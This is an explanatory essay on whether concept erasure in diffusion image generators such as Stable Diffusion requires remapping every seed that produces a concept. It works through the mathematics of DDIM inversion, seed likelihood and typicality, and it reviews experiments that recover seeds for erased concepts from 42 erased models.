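# Does forgetting in image generators require removing the seeds that produce a concept, or only the images that resemble it?

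## How seeds become images and what erasing a concept is meant to do

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of these generators are diffusion models, which start from a block of random numbers, called the seed, and clean it up in small steps until it becomes a picture. In this literature, "seed" means that initial noise, not the integer programmers use to set a random-number generator. Concept erasure means altering a trained model so that it no longer draws some category of content, such as churches, a painter's style, or nudity. Erasure is useful because models trained on enormous image collections pick up explicit, copyrighted and private material, and retraining from scratch every time someone finds a new problem is usually impractical.

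A model altered to forget churches draws something else when asked for one with an ordinary random seed. By the usual test, the erasure worked. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, presented at the 2025 CVPR computer-vision conference, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues took pictures of churches, searched for seeds from which the altered model would reproduce them, and found some. Has the model forgotten churches? Would it have forgotten them if someone altered it again so that those particular seeds produced barns? And would that second alteration be needed, given that nobody who simply typed "church" was getting one?

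### From noise to picture

The erased models in that study's main experiments all descend from Stable Diffusion 1.4, though a supplementary test used another generator, Flux. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computation. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a smaller block of numbers, the latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. The diffusion process runs on latents. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* gives a training resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 colour values. The latent is 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384 numbers, so the network handles 48 times fewer numbers than it would if it worked on pixels.

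Training works by spoiling pictures on purpose. Take the latent $z_0$ of a training picture and mix it with noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, so the picture is slightly grainy at small $t$ and mostly static at large $t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, with weights $\theta$, receives the mixture $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt $c$, and training adjusts the weights until its output matches the noise that was added. At step $T$ almost nothing of any picture remains, so *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) fixes the starting distribution for generation as a standard normal, which is neither learned nor stored in the weights.

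Generation then goes in the other direction:

1. Draw a seed $z_T$: 16,384 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Let the network estimate the noise in it, given the prompt. Use the estimate to form a guess at the finished latent, then step to a slightly less noisy mixture. Repeat, typically a few dozen times.
3. Run the decoder once to turn the final latent $z_0$ into pixels.

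The prompt enters during the second stage, through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the words into vectors. Two learned matrices convert those vectors into "keys" and "values", and a third converts the half-finished picture into "queries". The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to that part of the picture. So the word "church" affects the picture only through the key and value matrices, which makes them an obvious place to intervene.

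### Why a seed fixes a picture, and how to run the process backwards

In the original sampling procedure for diffusion models, fresh random noise comes in at every step. The same seed can then lead to very different pictures, and, as *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) points out, no single latent space exists in which a picture would have an address. Song and colleagues generalised the step. Writing $\hat\epsilon$ for the network's noise estimate, it becomes

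$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

The fraction is the current guess at the clean latent, the middle term moves back towards the noise, and the last term adds fresh randomness. Setting every $\sigma_t$ to zero removes that randomness and gives the DDIM sampler, which needs no retraining because it uses the same network. With the weights and the prompt fixed, the picture is then a function of the seed alone, $G_\theta(z, c)$. The seed also carries most of the content. When Song and colleagues started from one seed and varied the number of steps, pictures from 20 steps were often already very similar to pictures from 1,000, apart from details.

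The phrase "the seeds that produce churches" has a clear meaning only in this deterministic setting. Under the older sampler, a seed has at most some chance of becoming a church. Even under DDIM, the phrase is shorthand for seeds that produce churches with a given model, prompt and sampler, because the same seed gives a different picture under a different prompt, and possibly under different weights.

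Determinism also makes inversion possible, meaning the search for a seed from which the model reproduces a given picture. Each DDIM step has the form $z_{t-1} = m_t z_t + n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, where $m_t$ and $n_t$ are known constants. Solve for the noisier latent:

$$z_t = \frac{z_{t-1} - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{m_t}$$

The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. The simplest remedy is to feed the network $z_{t-1}$ instead, assuming that neighbouring steps are close enough. They are closer when there are more of them. On a test set of tiny photographs, Song and colleagues measured a mean squared reconstruction error of 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 500. Later methods put a guess for $z_t$ into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing much. ReNoise, the method Rusanovsky and colleagues mainly used, is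 one of these methods.

Inversion does not reliably recover the seed that a picture came from. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated pictures from known seeds, inverted the pictures, and compared the recovered seeds with the originals. For a model of churches, ReNoise reproduced the pictures almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0003, yet its seeds missed the true ones by 0.38 per coordinate, where two unrelated random seeds would differ by 2 on average. For a model of faces, the reconstructions were even better but the seeds were worse, off by 0.88, and the outline of the person's head was visible in what should have been featureless static. These models take no prompt and operate directly on pixels, so the figures may not carry over to Stable Diffusion. But presumably an inversion method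 can still find a seed that works there without finding the one that random drawing would have supplied.

### Four ways to erase a concept

Erasure methods come in several families, and the families overlap.

ESD, a method that recurs throughout this literature, fine-tunes the network with the word "church" as input, pushing its noise estimate away from the direction that would have led to a church. UCE instead edits the cross-attention weights directly, without a lengthy training run. It calculates new key and value matrices under which "church" has the effect of a harmless or empty phrase. AC redirects the concept to a substitute by training the model until its response to "Van Gogh painting" matches its response to plain "painting". Other methods work from pictures, raising the denoising loss on images of the concept, which is roughly the reverse of ordinary training, while trying to keep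 the loss low on everything else.

All of these alter weights. Rusanovsky and colleagues also mention approaches that leave the denoising network unchanged and change the sampling procedure or the text embeddings instead.

None of these methods deletes a seed, and it's hard to see what deleting one would involve. Seeds come from a random-number generator outside the network, and erasure doesn't change their distribution over the 16,384-dimensional space. It can change which image the model produces from a seed. "Removing" the seeds of a concept therefore has to mean remapping them, by changing the model from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ so that seeds which gave churches under $G_\theta$ give something else under $G_{\theta'}$. Any successful erasure remaps some seeds for the prompts it targets, and the dispute is over how much remapping is needed for forgetting.

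### What would count as forgetting

Rusanovsky and colleagues define a model as having forgotten an image if it can no longer generate that image "with a reasonable likelihood". It has forgotten a concept if it can no longer generate, with a reasonable likelihood, any image that belongs to the concept. For the concept of a church, that means any picture containing one. Neither definition depends on whether the image was in the training data.

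The phrase "reasonable likelihood" could refer to two different quantities. The concept probability is how often a randomly drawn seed produces a church when the prompt is applied. The seed likelihood is the density of the standard normal distribution at one particular seed. Rusanovsky and colleagues measure the seed likelihood. They hypothesize that a properly erased model should have no high-likelihood seed from which it generates a high-quality image of the erased concept, and to test this they assume they already have both the prompt and the target image.

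For a seed $z$ of $k$ numbers, the negative logarithm of the density is $\tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$, which depends only on the seed's length $\lVert z\rVert$. The most likely seed is therefore the zero vector. The supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) shows the image Stable Diffusion generates from this seed with the prompt "cat". The image is poor because random draws essentially never produce a zero vector and training did not prepare the network for one. In practice, then, a "high-likelihood" seed is one whose density is typical of random draws, and Rusanovsky and colleagues accordingly score seeds relative to such draws.

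In a further experiment, Rusanovsky and colleagues found many well-separated seeds for a single picture. This led them to ask whether remapping all of these seeds to images that do not resemble the picture would be sufficient for forgetting, and whether it would be necessary. They posed both questions in the same words in their 2024 preprint. The conference version also cites an appendix, where they extend the count to 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck but answer neither question.

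The wording concerns one picture. A picture of a different church in another country does not resemble the first, so someone could remap every seed of the first picture to the second and satisfy the wording, yet the model would generate churches as often as before. For the question to apply to concepts, the seeds must map to images that contain no church.

Forgetting can be judged by two standards. The *seed criterion* turns the hypothesis above into a requirement that an erased model should have no likely seed that produces a good image of the concept. The *output criterion* is that an erased model, in use, should not produce the concept, even if a search can find seeds that do.

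A model can easily meet one criterion and fail the other. Suppose an erased model draws a church for one seed in a trillion. It meets the output criterion for ordinary purposes, because users will almost certainly never see a church, but it fails the seed criterion, because some seeds of typical likelihood still produce one. Another model might meet the seed criterion and fail the output criterion, if it has no likely church seed under the prompt "church" but still draws a church in the background of "a village wedding".

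Someone who publishes a model's weights may well prefer the seed criterion, because anyone with the weights can search for seeds, and a surviving seed might be a sign that the information is still in the model. But this search starts from a picture of a church. A person who already has the picture gains little by getting the model to copy it, and users who draw seeds at random don't run such a search.

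Under the seed criterion, remapping every likely church seed to church-free images is necessary and sufficient by definition. The two questions therefore need investigation only under the output criterion, or when the remapping covers only some of the seeds.

Which brings up the last ambiguity. "The seeds have been removed" can be any of four claims about an erased model and a prompt:

- No seed whatsoever yields the concept.
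- No likely seed yields it, though freakish ones may.
- The seeds that yield it have negligible total probability, so that the concept probability is close to zero.
- Somebody compiled a list of seeds that yield it, and every seed on the list now leads elsewhere.

The claim that no seed at all yields the concept is the strongest, and probably stronger than anyone needs, because it covers vectors too unlikely for any sampler to draw in practice. If no likely seed yields the concept, the total probability of producing it is negligible too, because almost every random draw is a likely seed. The converse fails, as the one-in-a-trillion model shows. Redirecting a list of seeds guarantees nothing about seeds outside it. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose to stop at 1,000 garbage-truck seeds, and they suspect that there are more. Their phrase "all these possible seeds" could mean the seeds that a search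 has found or every seed that a search could find, and whether removing them is sufficient may well depend on which is meant.

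## What mathematics says about removing a seed

Mathematics alone can settle the strongest of those four claims, that no seed yields the concept. The claim is false for a smooth network with an exact sampler, and no change to the weights can make it true as long as the network stays smooth.

### Every latent has exactly one seed

Imagine taking ever more and ever smaller DDIM steps, until the latent glides from noise to picture instead of jumping. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives the equation of this motion, which it calls the probability flow. For the type of noise that Stable Diffusion uses, the equation is

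$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\,\big[\,z + s_\theta(z,t,c)\,\big]$$

The number $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which noise is added. The vector $s_\theta$ is the score, the network's estimate of the direction in which the probability of noisy latents rises fastest. It is the network's noise estimate, rescaled as $s_\theta = -\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Running the equation from $t=0$ to $t=T$ turns a latent image into a seed, and running it backward turns a seed into a latent image.

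At any moment, the equation gives each latent one velocity, so if two paths met, they would have to be the same path at all earlier and later times. Two different seeds therefore can't end at the same latent. Running the equation from any latent up to $T$ gives a seed, and running it back from that seed returns the latent. The map $G_\theta(\cdot,c)$ from seeds to latents is thus one-to-one and reaches every latent. Every latent that decodes to a church therefore has a seed in the original model and in every erased version of it.

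The existence of a seed alone is not evidence that the network remembers churches, because this argument also holds for a network that has learned nothing about them. For a model trained only on pure noise, the ideal score is $-z$, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the latents don't change. Every latent is then its own seed, including the latents of church images.

The argument holds for only one prompt at a time, because $c$ appears in the equation and so each prompt gives its own one-to-one map.

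The network must also be smooth, meaning that its outputs for two latents never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between those latents (a Lipschitz condition). Otherwise paths could merge or run off to infinity. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* states this condition for the version of the process that adds fresh noise, and the deterministic version needs one of the same kind. The calculation becomes unstable very close to $t=0$, so for this type of noise the paper's sampler stops at $t=0.001$ on a time scale from 0 to 1.

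Finally, the solver has to be exact, but practical samplers of this kind approximate the continuous motion with finite time steps, as *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A single DDIM step $z_{t-1} = m_t z_t + n_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is guaranteed to be one-to-one if $|n_t|\,L < m_t$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two latents at that step. The same inequality guarantees that the repeated guessing used in fixed-point inversion converges to a single answer. If the step is too long to satisfy the inequality, two seeds may reach the same latent, and there is no longer a guarantee that every latent has a seed.

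The 1,000 seeds that Rusanovsky and colleagues found for one garbage truck are consistent with the one-to-one argument. They first searched for different latents that decode to nearly the same picture, then inverted each one to find its seed. The argument matches each latent to one seed, but many latents decode to pictures that resemble the target.

### Concept probability is the size of a set of seeds

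Let $C$ be the set of latents that decode to a picture with a church in it. The seeds that lead there form the set

$$S_\theta(c) = \{\,z : G_\theta(z,c)\in C\,\}$$

The generator draws its seed from a standard normal distribution, and a church appears exactly when the seed falls in this set. So the concept probability is

$$P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c) = \int_{S_\theta(c)} \varphi(z)\,dz, \qquad \varphi(z) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$$

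where $k$ is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This step doesn't even need a one-to-one map. Any deterministic sampler will do.

For a single prompt, removing seeds is therefore equivalent to removing images. A seed belongs to the altered model's set exactly when the altered model turns it into an image of a church, so the set has negligible probability exactly when the model has a negligible chance of producing a church.

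The set in question, though, belongs to the *altered* model. Redirecting every seed that produced a church in the *original* model is different, because each church latent must still come from some seed, so new seeds will produce them. Suppose someone alters a model so that it reverses the sign of every number in the seed before it starts. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the model still produces every image exactly as often as before. But each old church seed now produces whatever the seed with opposite signs used to produce. If none of those opposite seeds used to produce churches, the alteration has redirected all the old church seeds without removing any churches.

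Removing seeds also differs from removing images when only some of the seeds are redirected. A list of 1,000 seeds is 1,000 points in a continuous space, so its total probability is zero. A smooth model can't redirect a seed without also changing its output for nearby seeds, but those nearby seeds have very little probability too. Two random seeds typically lie about 181 apart, and a ball of radius 100 around a typical seed holds less than $10^{-2000}$ of the probability. A thousand such balls together hold less than $10^{-1997}$. If redirecting a list of seeds makes churches rarer, the change to the weights must have affected seeds far from those on the list. How far the effect spreads depends on training and can't be derived from this geometry.

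The two acts also differ when the prompt changes, as with the village wedding. How often users see a church is given by the average $\sum_c \pi(c)\,P_\theta(\text{church}\mid c)$, where $\pi(c)$ is how often they type prompt $c$. Clearing the set for one prompt affects only that prompt's term.

Changing the sampler has a similar effect. With a few more or fewer steps, seeds near the edge of the set may enter or leave it. If the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the seed alone no longer determines the image, so the set no longer exists. If the score were exact, the deterministic and noisy processes would produce churches equally often, because they share the same distribution at every moment. A trained network only approximates the score, so *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the two processes as separate probability models. A low concept probability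 measured with one sampler is good reason to expect a low one with the other, but it doesn't prove it.

### A likely seed can belong to an unlikely image

Seed likelihood, $\varphi(z)$, has a counterpart for pictures. Image likelihood is the density that the model gives to one latent image, and the change-of-variables formula connects the two. If $z$ is the seed of the latent image $x$, then

$$p_\theta(x\mid c) = \varphi(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

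The determinant measures how much a small region around the image grows or shrinks when the generator, run backwards, maps it to seed space. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) explain in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density goes up where a map brings points closer together and down where it spreads them apart.

For the probability flow, the logarithm of the formula becomes a sum along the path:

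$$\log p_\theta(z_0\mid c) = \log\varphi(z_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(z_t,t,c)\,dt$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity from the probability-flow equation, and its divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v_\theta$ is the rate at which the flow expands volume. The flow is a normalizing flow, a type of generator built to be invertible, and researchers have altered some generators of this type to forget. In principle, then, anyone with the weights can calculate an image's likelihood. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* does this by estimating the divergence with random test vectors.

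Rusanovsky and colleagues measure the seed term, $\log\varphi(z_T)$, and leave out the integral, which can be enormous in 16,384 dimensions. A generator that stretches every direction by 1% lowers the image likelihood by a factor of more than $10^{70}$ without changing the seed likelihood. Both likelihoods are densities rather than probabilities, so finding out how often churches appear requires adding up image likelihood over all the latents in $C$, or equivalently seed likelihood over all the seeds in $S_\theta(c)$.

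### An invented example with one number

The following generator is made up for illustration. Its seed is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, and its image is also a single number. Before erasure, the generator outputs the seed unchanged. Images between 1.5 and 2.0 count as churches.

Here are two ways to erase them. Both keep the map continuous and one-to-one, and both preserve the order of the images.

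| Generator | Seeds that give a church | Chance of a church | Highest density among those seeds | Chance of an image below 1.5 | Chance of an image above 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 to 2.0 | 4.4% | 0.130 | 93.3% | 2.3% |
| Church seeds squeezed | 1.7000 to 1.7001 | 0.00094% | 0.094 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Church seeds pushed into the tail | 4.28 to 5.00 | 0.00091% | 0.00004 | 99.999% | 0.00003% |

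The squeezed generator produces a church about once in 106,000 attempts, compared with once in 23 for the original, so for most purposes it meets the output criterion. It fails the seed criterion because 1.70005, an ordinary seed, still produces a church.

The likelihood of a seed can rise even when its image becomes less likely. The church at 1.75, in the middle of the range, used to come from seed 1.75, which has a density of 0.086. It now comes from seed 1.70005, which has a slightly higher density of 0.094. Yet the likelihood of the image has fallen about 4,600-fold, because the generator now stretches a narrow range of seeds to 5,000 times its width to cover all the churches.

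So remapping every likely church seed isn't necessary for the output criterion. Remapping nearly all of their probability is.

The effect on neighbouring images depends on which seeds produce which images. In the squeezed generator, suppose that seeds from 1.0 to 1.7 now cover images from 1.0 to 1.5, and seeds from 1.7001 to 2.5 cover images from 2.0 to 2.5. Seeds below 1.0 or above 2.5 produce the same images as before. The 4.4 percentage points that the churches lost then go to their immediate neighbours, roughly half to each side.

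The third generator makes churches about as rare as the second does, so counting churches in random output would hardly distinguish the two. But the third also meets the seed criterion, since no seed of ordinary density produces a church any more. Erasing churches this way also removes almost all images above 2.0. Those images have to stay beyond the churches, so their seeds now start at 5.00, and their share drops from 2.3% to 0.00003%.

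Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions a continuous one-to-one map can exchange the densities of two points and leave the distribution as a whole unchanged, by rotating a small region that contains both points. Images on the far side of a concept can therefore keep ordinary seeds. Images right at its border can't, because a continuous map keeps their seeds close to those of the concept. If churches are moved to seeds in the tail of the distribution, a barn with something very like a steeple moves there too. How quickly the damage fades with distance depends on how sharply the network can bend the map, so a smoother network would presumably affect more of the neighbouring images.

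### What "likely" means in 16,384 dimensions

With 16,384 numbers in the seed, the formula for the negative logarithm of seed likelihood becomes

$$-\log\varphi(z) = 15{,}056 + \tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The squared length is a sum of 16,384 squares, each of which averages 1, so for random draws the whole expression has a mean of about 23,248 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8192}$, or about 90.5. The typical length is $\sqrt{16384} = 128$, give or take 0.7. Almost every seed the generator draws lies in a thin shell near that length, far from the centre.

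The all-zero seed has a negative log-likelihood of 15,056, which makes its density $e^{8192}$ times that of a typical seed, but it gives a poor picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues showed this in a series of pictures for which they kept the direction of a random seed and set its length to 0, 100, 128, 150 and 180. The negative log-likelihood rises steadily from about 15,000 to 31,200 across the series, but picture quality neither rises nor falls steadily with it. *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023) reports a systematic version of this experiment, with image-quality and classifier scores, and finds that the pictures get worse as the length moves away from 128, whether the seed becomes more likely or less likely.

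The word for what random draws have in common is typicality. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, took it up to explain a puzzle: an image model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, though it never generated house numbers. The typical set of a distribution contains the points whose negative log-density is within some small $\varepsilon$ of its average. For a standard normal distribution this works out as

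$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,k - \lVert z\rVert^2\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

which is the thin shell again. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that the notion is hard to extend beyond simple cases such as distributions with independent components. Seeds happen to be such a case, so the shell itself is well defined. The same paper also discusses carrying data back to a simple distribution through a learned model and testing typicality there, which is close to what seed inversion does. It suggests that this may require a much more accurate model than generating plausible pictures does. That is a worry for erased models, since erasure deliberately spoils the model's account of the very images under test.

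A typical length isn't enough to make a seed usable, either. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a seed whose entries were all the same number, scaled to the most likely length. Its likelihood was typical of random draws, but generation failed. Across a set of such deliberately defective seeds, likelihood couldn't separate the failures from random draws, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a seed's entries together follow the bell curve, detected all of them.

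Bodin and colleagues also applied the test to seeds they had recovered by inverting 200 photographs. Many of these seeds reproduced their photograph well but failed the test badly. So in Stable Diffusion too, a seed can work without resembling one drawn at random. The test ignores the order of a seed's entries and therefore can't detect correlations between neighbouring ones, such as the head-shaped outline that an earlier inversion experiment left in what should have been static.

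### Why the shell hides rare concepts

The invented example is a bigger problem for the seed criterion when the seed has 16,384 dimensions. Suppose only the first number in the seed determines whether the picture shows a church, and the other 16,383 determine everything else.

If churches come from seeds whose first number is between 1.7000 and 1.7001, those seeds are as typical as any others, just as in one dimension. The version with churches in the tail, between 4.28 and 5.00, passed the seed criterion in one dimension. In 16,384 dimensions, however, the unusual first number adds only 9 or 10 to a negative log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 90.5, which is too little to notice from seed likelihood. To shift it by even two standard deviations, the first number would have to be around 19, which happens with a probability of the order of $10^{-80}$.

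So a concept can be extremely rare even if all its seeds lie in the shell. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their own test can fail to detect a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's, and a rare slice of the shell is such a case. Overlooking seeds outside the shell is much less of a danger, because their total probability is almost zero. Showing that no typical seed gives a church would therefore be strong evidence of erasure for that prompt, if anyone could do it. But the concept could have almost any probability if one typical seed does give a church, including a probability far too small for a user to notice.

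### The coordinates problem

A more basic objection to seed likelihood is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh make this point about anomaly detection, where people flag a data point as odd if a model gives it low density. They show that an invertible change of coordinates, which loses no information, can put the points in any order of density. It can even make the distribution uniform, so that every point has density 1. A typicality test does not help in those coordinates, because it accepts every point.

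A computer can produce a normally distributed number by drawing a uniform number between 0 and 1 and transforming it. If we call the 16,384 uniform numbers the seed, instead of the normally distributed numbers computed from them, the generator and its pictures stay the same, but all seeds are equally likely, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether a church has a likely seed.

The normal coordinates don't seem arbitrary here, because training used them, the network receives them as input, and a seed of length zero generates badly whatever coordinates describe it. Seed likelihood is therefore a reasonable check on whether the network can handle a given seed, but it still doesn't measure memory. The exchange of two points that Le Lan and Dinh describe works within a standard normal distribution, so someone could place such a map in front of a generator and move the seed of one particular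 church out of the shell. A test on that picture would then find an unlikely seed, which would suggest forgetting, even though the generator's output would have exactly the same distribution as before.

The trick can't hide a whole concept that appears often. A map that preserves the distribution may move the church seeds, but it also preserves their total probability. Le Lan and Dinh point out that invertible changes of coordinates in general don't change probability masses, and a concept's probability is a probability mass. They add that such masses depend on a deliberate choice of how to divide up the space. For churches, the choice is where to draw the boundary of $C$, and whether $C$ includes the barn with something very like a steeple will depend on the classifier.

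## Experiments that recover seeds from erased models

Finding an ordinary seed for a concept might show that the model still remembers it, but doesn't show how often the concept appears. Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for such seeds in 42 erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each version was supposed to have forgotten one of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, or tench, a freshwater fish.

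The versions came from nine erasure methods: ESD, UCE, AC, EraseDiff, Forget-Me-Not (FMN), SalUn, Scissorhands, SPM and AdvUnlearn. ESD, FMN, SPM and AdvUnlearn covered all six concepts. AC covered only Van Gogh, UCE covered Van Gogh and nudity, and EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands covered everything except Van Gogh.

### How the test works

For each concept, the test needs a set of captioned pictures that show it and a reference set of captioned pictures that don't. The reference pictures came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. Each picture then goes through the same steps:

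1. The encoder compresses the picture into a latent.
2. ReNoise runs the erased model backwards from that latent, with the caption as the prompt, and arrives at a seed. It takes 50 steps and refines each one five times.
3. The erased model runs forwards from the seed and produces a reconstruction.

Rusanovsky and colleagues then ask how closely the reconstruction matches the original and how likely the seed is.

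They measure the match by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. The unit is the decibel (dB), and every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. They treat 25 dB as high quality, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels per pixel.

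For likelihood, they found the raw values hard to interpret, so they constructed a relative distance. Let $E$ be the pictures of the erased concept, $R$ the reference pictures and $\mathcal N$ a large number of random seeds. Each group has its own distribution of negative log-likelihoods, NLL for short. The relative distance is

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R) = \frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}$$

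If two distributions are pictured as heaps of sand, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between them measures how far the sand in one heap has to move to take the shape of the other.

A relative distance near 1 means that the seeds for pictures of the erased concept are about as unusual as those for any other photograph. A high value means that the concept's seeds are much more unusual, which is what Rusanovsky and colleagues hope to see after erasure. Their illustration of successful erasure has a relative distance of 43, with concept seeds averaging an NLL of about 34,400. Such seeds would have a length of about 197, compared with 128 for random seeds. The researchers take a value below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

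The published values make sense only if the distances are squared. In the same illustration, the relative distance is 2.49. The mean NLL of the concept seeds is 2,700 above that of random draws, and the mean NLL of the reference seeds is 1,700 above it. The ratio of those gaps is 1.6, and the ratio of their squares is 2.5. A relative distance of 2.49 therefore means that the concept seeds are about 1.6 times as far from random draws as the reference seeds are.

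### One seed for every picture

The unaltered model's results on the same test are the baseline. The figures below come from the supplement by Rusanovsky and colleagues.

| Concept | Erased models | PSNR after erasure (dB) | PSNR, unaltered (dB) | Relative distance after erasure | Relative distance, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 6 | 27.17–27.60 | 27.61 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |
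| Church | 7 | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
| Garbage truck | 7 | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05–1.94 | 1.98 |
| Parachute | 7 | 32.29–32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench | 7 | 31.40–31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |

Every erased model could reproduce pictures of the concept it was supposed to have forgotten, with average quality above 25 dB. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the church reconstructions, whichever model had made them.

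The models differ very little. The best and worst PSNR for churches are 28.76 and 28.71 dB, which correspond to errors that differ by about a twentieth of one brightness level. For tench, six of the seven erased models match the unaltered one to the second decimal, and AdvUnlearn differs by 0.01 dB. Concepts differ much more, which Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute to texture, since brushstrokes and brickwork are harder to reproduce than skin or sky.

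The ESD model that erased parachutes has the highest relative distance, given as 2.43 in the supplement and 2.49 in the main text. Rusanovsky and colleagues argue that even this best case leaves considerable overlap between the seeds of parachutes and those of other pictures. But the unaltered model scores 2.17 on the same pictures.

Of the 42 erased models, 30 have a lower relative distance than the unaltered model, three tie with it, and nine have a higher one. Taken at face value, the measure would imply that erasure usually strengthened a model's memory of the concept.

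### Two explanations for the same numbers

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that erasure did not remove the concept from the models. They argue that it made the concept harder to reach by describing it in words, but images of the concept still have plausible seeds. This is believable because most of these methods target the concept's name. The numbers before and after erasure are nearly identical, as we would expect if erasure only cut the connection between the word "church" and images of churches.

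They would also be nearly identical if the test hardly depended on what a model has learned. Any competent denoiser might reproduce any photograph from some seed of roughly normal length, even a photograph of something it never learned to generate.

Several results in the study point towards this explanation. ReNoise is meant to work on arbitrary photographs, because people who want to edit a real photograph must first find a seed for it, even though the photograph may lie outside the model's distribution (Garibi, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024). On 3,865 COCO photographs and an unaltered SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReNoise reached 29.9 dB, compared with 26.0 dB for plain DDIM inversion with the same amount of computation. The 28.7 dB for a church is about what ReNoise achieves on photographs in general, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

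Inversion also tends to return seeds of ordinary likelihood, however the picture was made. The supplement by Rusanovsky and colleagues includes a picture that they generated from a seed with an NLL of about 80 million, which implies a length roughly a hundred times the normal one. When they inverted this picture, they got a seed with an NLL of about 24,000, which by itself would have suggested a plausible picture. The recovered seed reproduced the picture at 19.64 dB, which is poor, and they point to that as the warning sign.

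Likelihood also depends on the search settings. Increasing the refinements per step from five to ten lowered the PSNR for one church image from 26.3 to 16.9 dB, and according to the supplement, NLL drops sharply as refinements increase. By comparison, erasing churches changed the average PSNR by at most 0.05 dB.

The relative distance seems to depend mostly on the input pictures. In unaltered Stable Diffusion, it ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. Within a concept, erasure changed it by less than a quarter in 37 of the 42 models. Since the unaltered model already gives a value below 1 for tench, such a value doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with a model.

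The test does respond to some changes in a model. For nudity, EraseDiff and Scissorhands have relative distances of 0.54 and 0.80, well below the unaltered model's 1.37, because their seeds became less typical for both sets of pictures, but more so for the reference photographs. The square root of the published distance gives a root-mean-square gap from random draws. For the reference photographs, this gap rose from about 460 in the unaltered model to 1,700 in EraseDiff and 1,610 in Scissorhands. For the nudity pictures, it rose from about 540 to 1,250 and 1,450. Seed likelihood therefore changed in these networks, though the change looks more like general damage than the loss of one concept. The reconstructions were as good as before.

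The term "likely" also needs qualification. For churches in the unaltered model, the root-mean-square gap is about 640, or seven standard deviations of random draws, but this corresponds to a difference of only about 4% in the seed's length. The recovered seeds are therefore unusual as random samples, though perhaps not unusual enough to disrupt the network. Garibi and colleagues also point out that the noise predicted during inversion often departs from uncorrelated Gaussian noise, and they offer an optional correction. Seed likelihood depends only on length, so it doesn't reflect such correlations.

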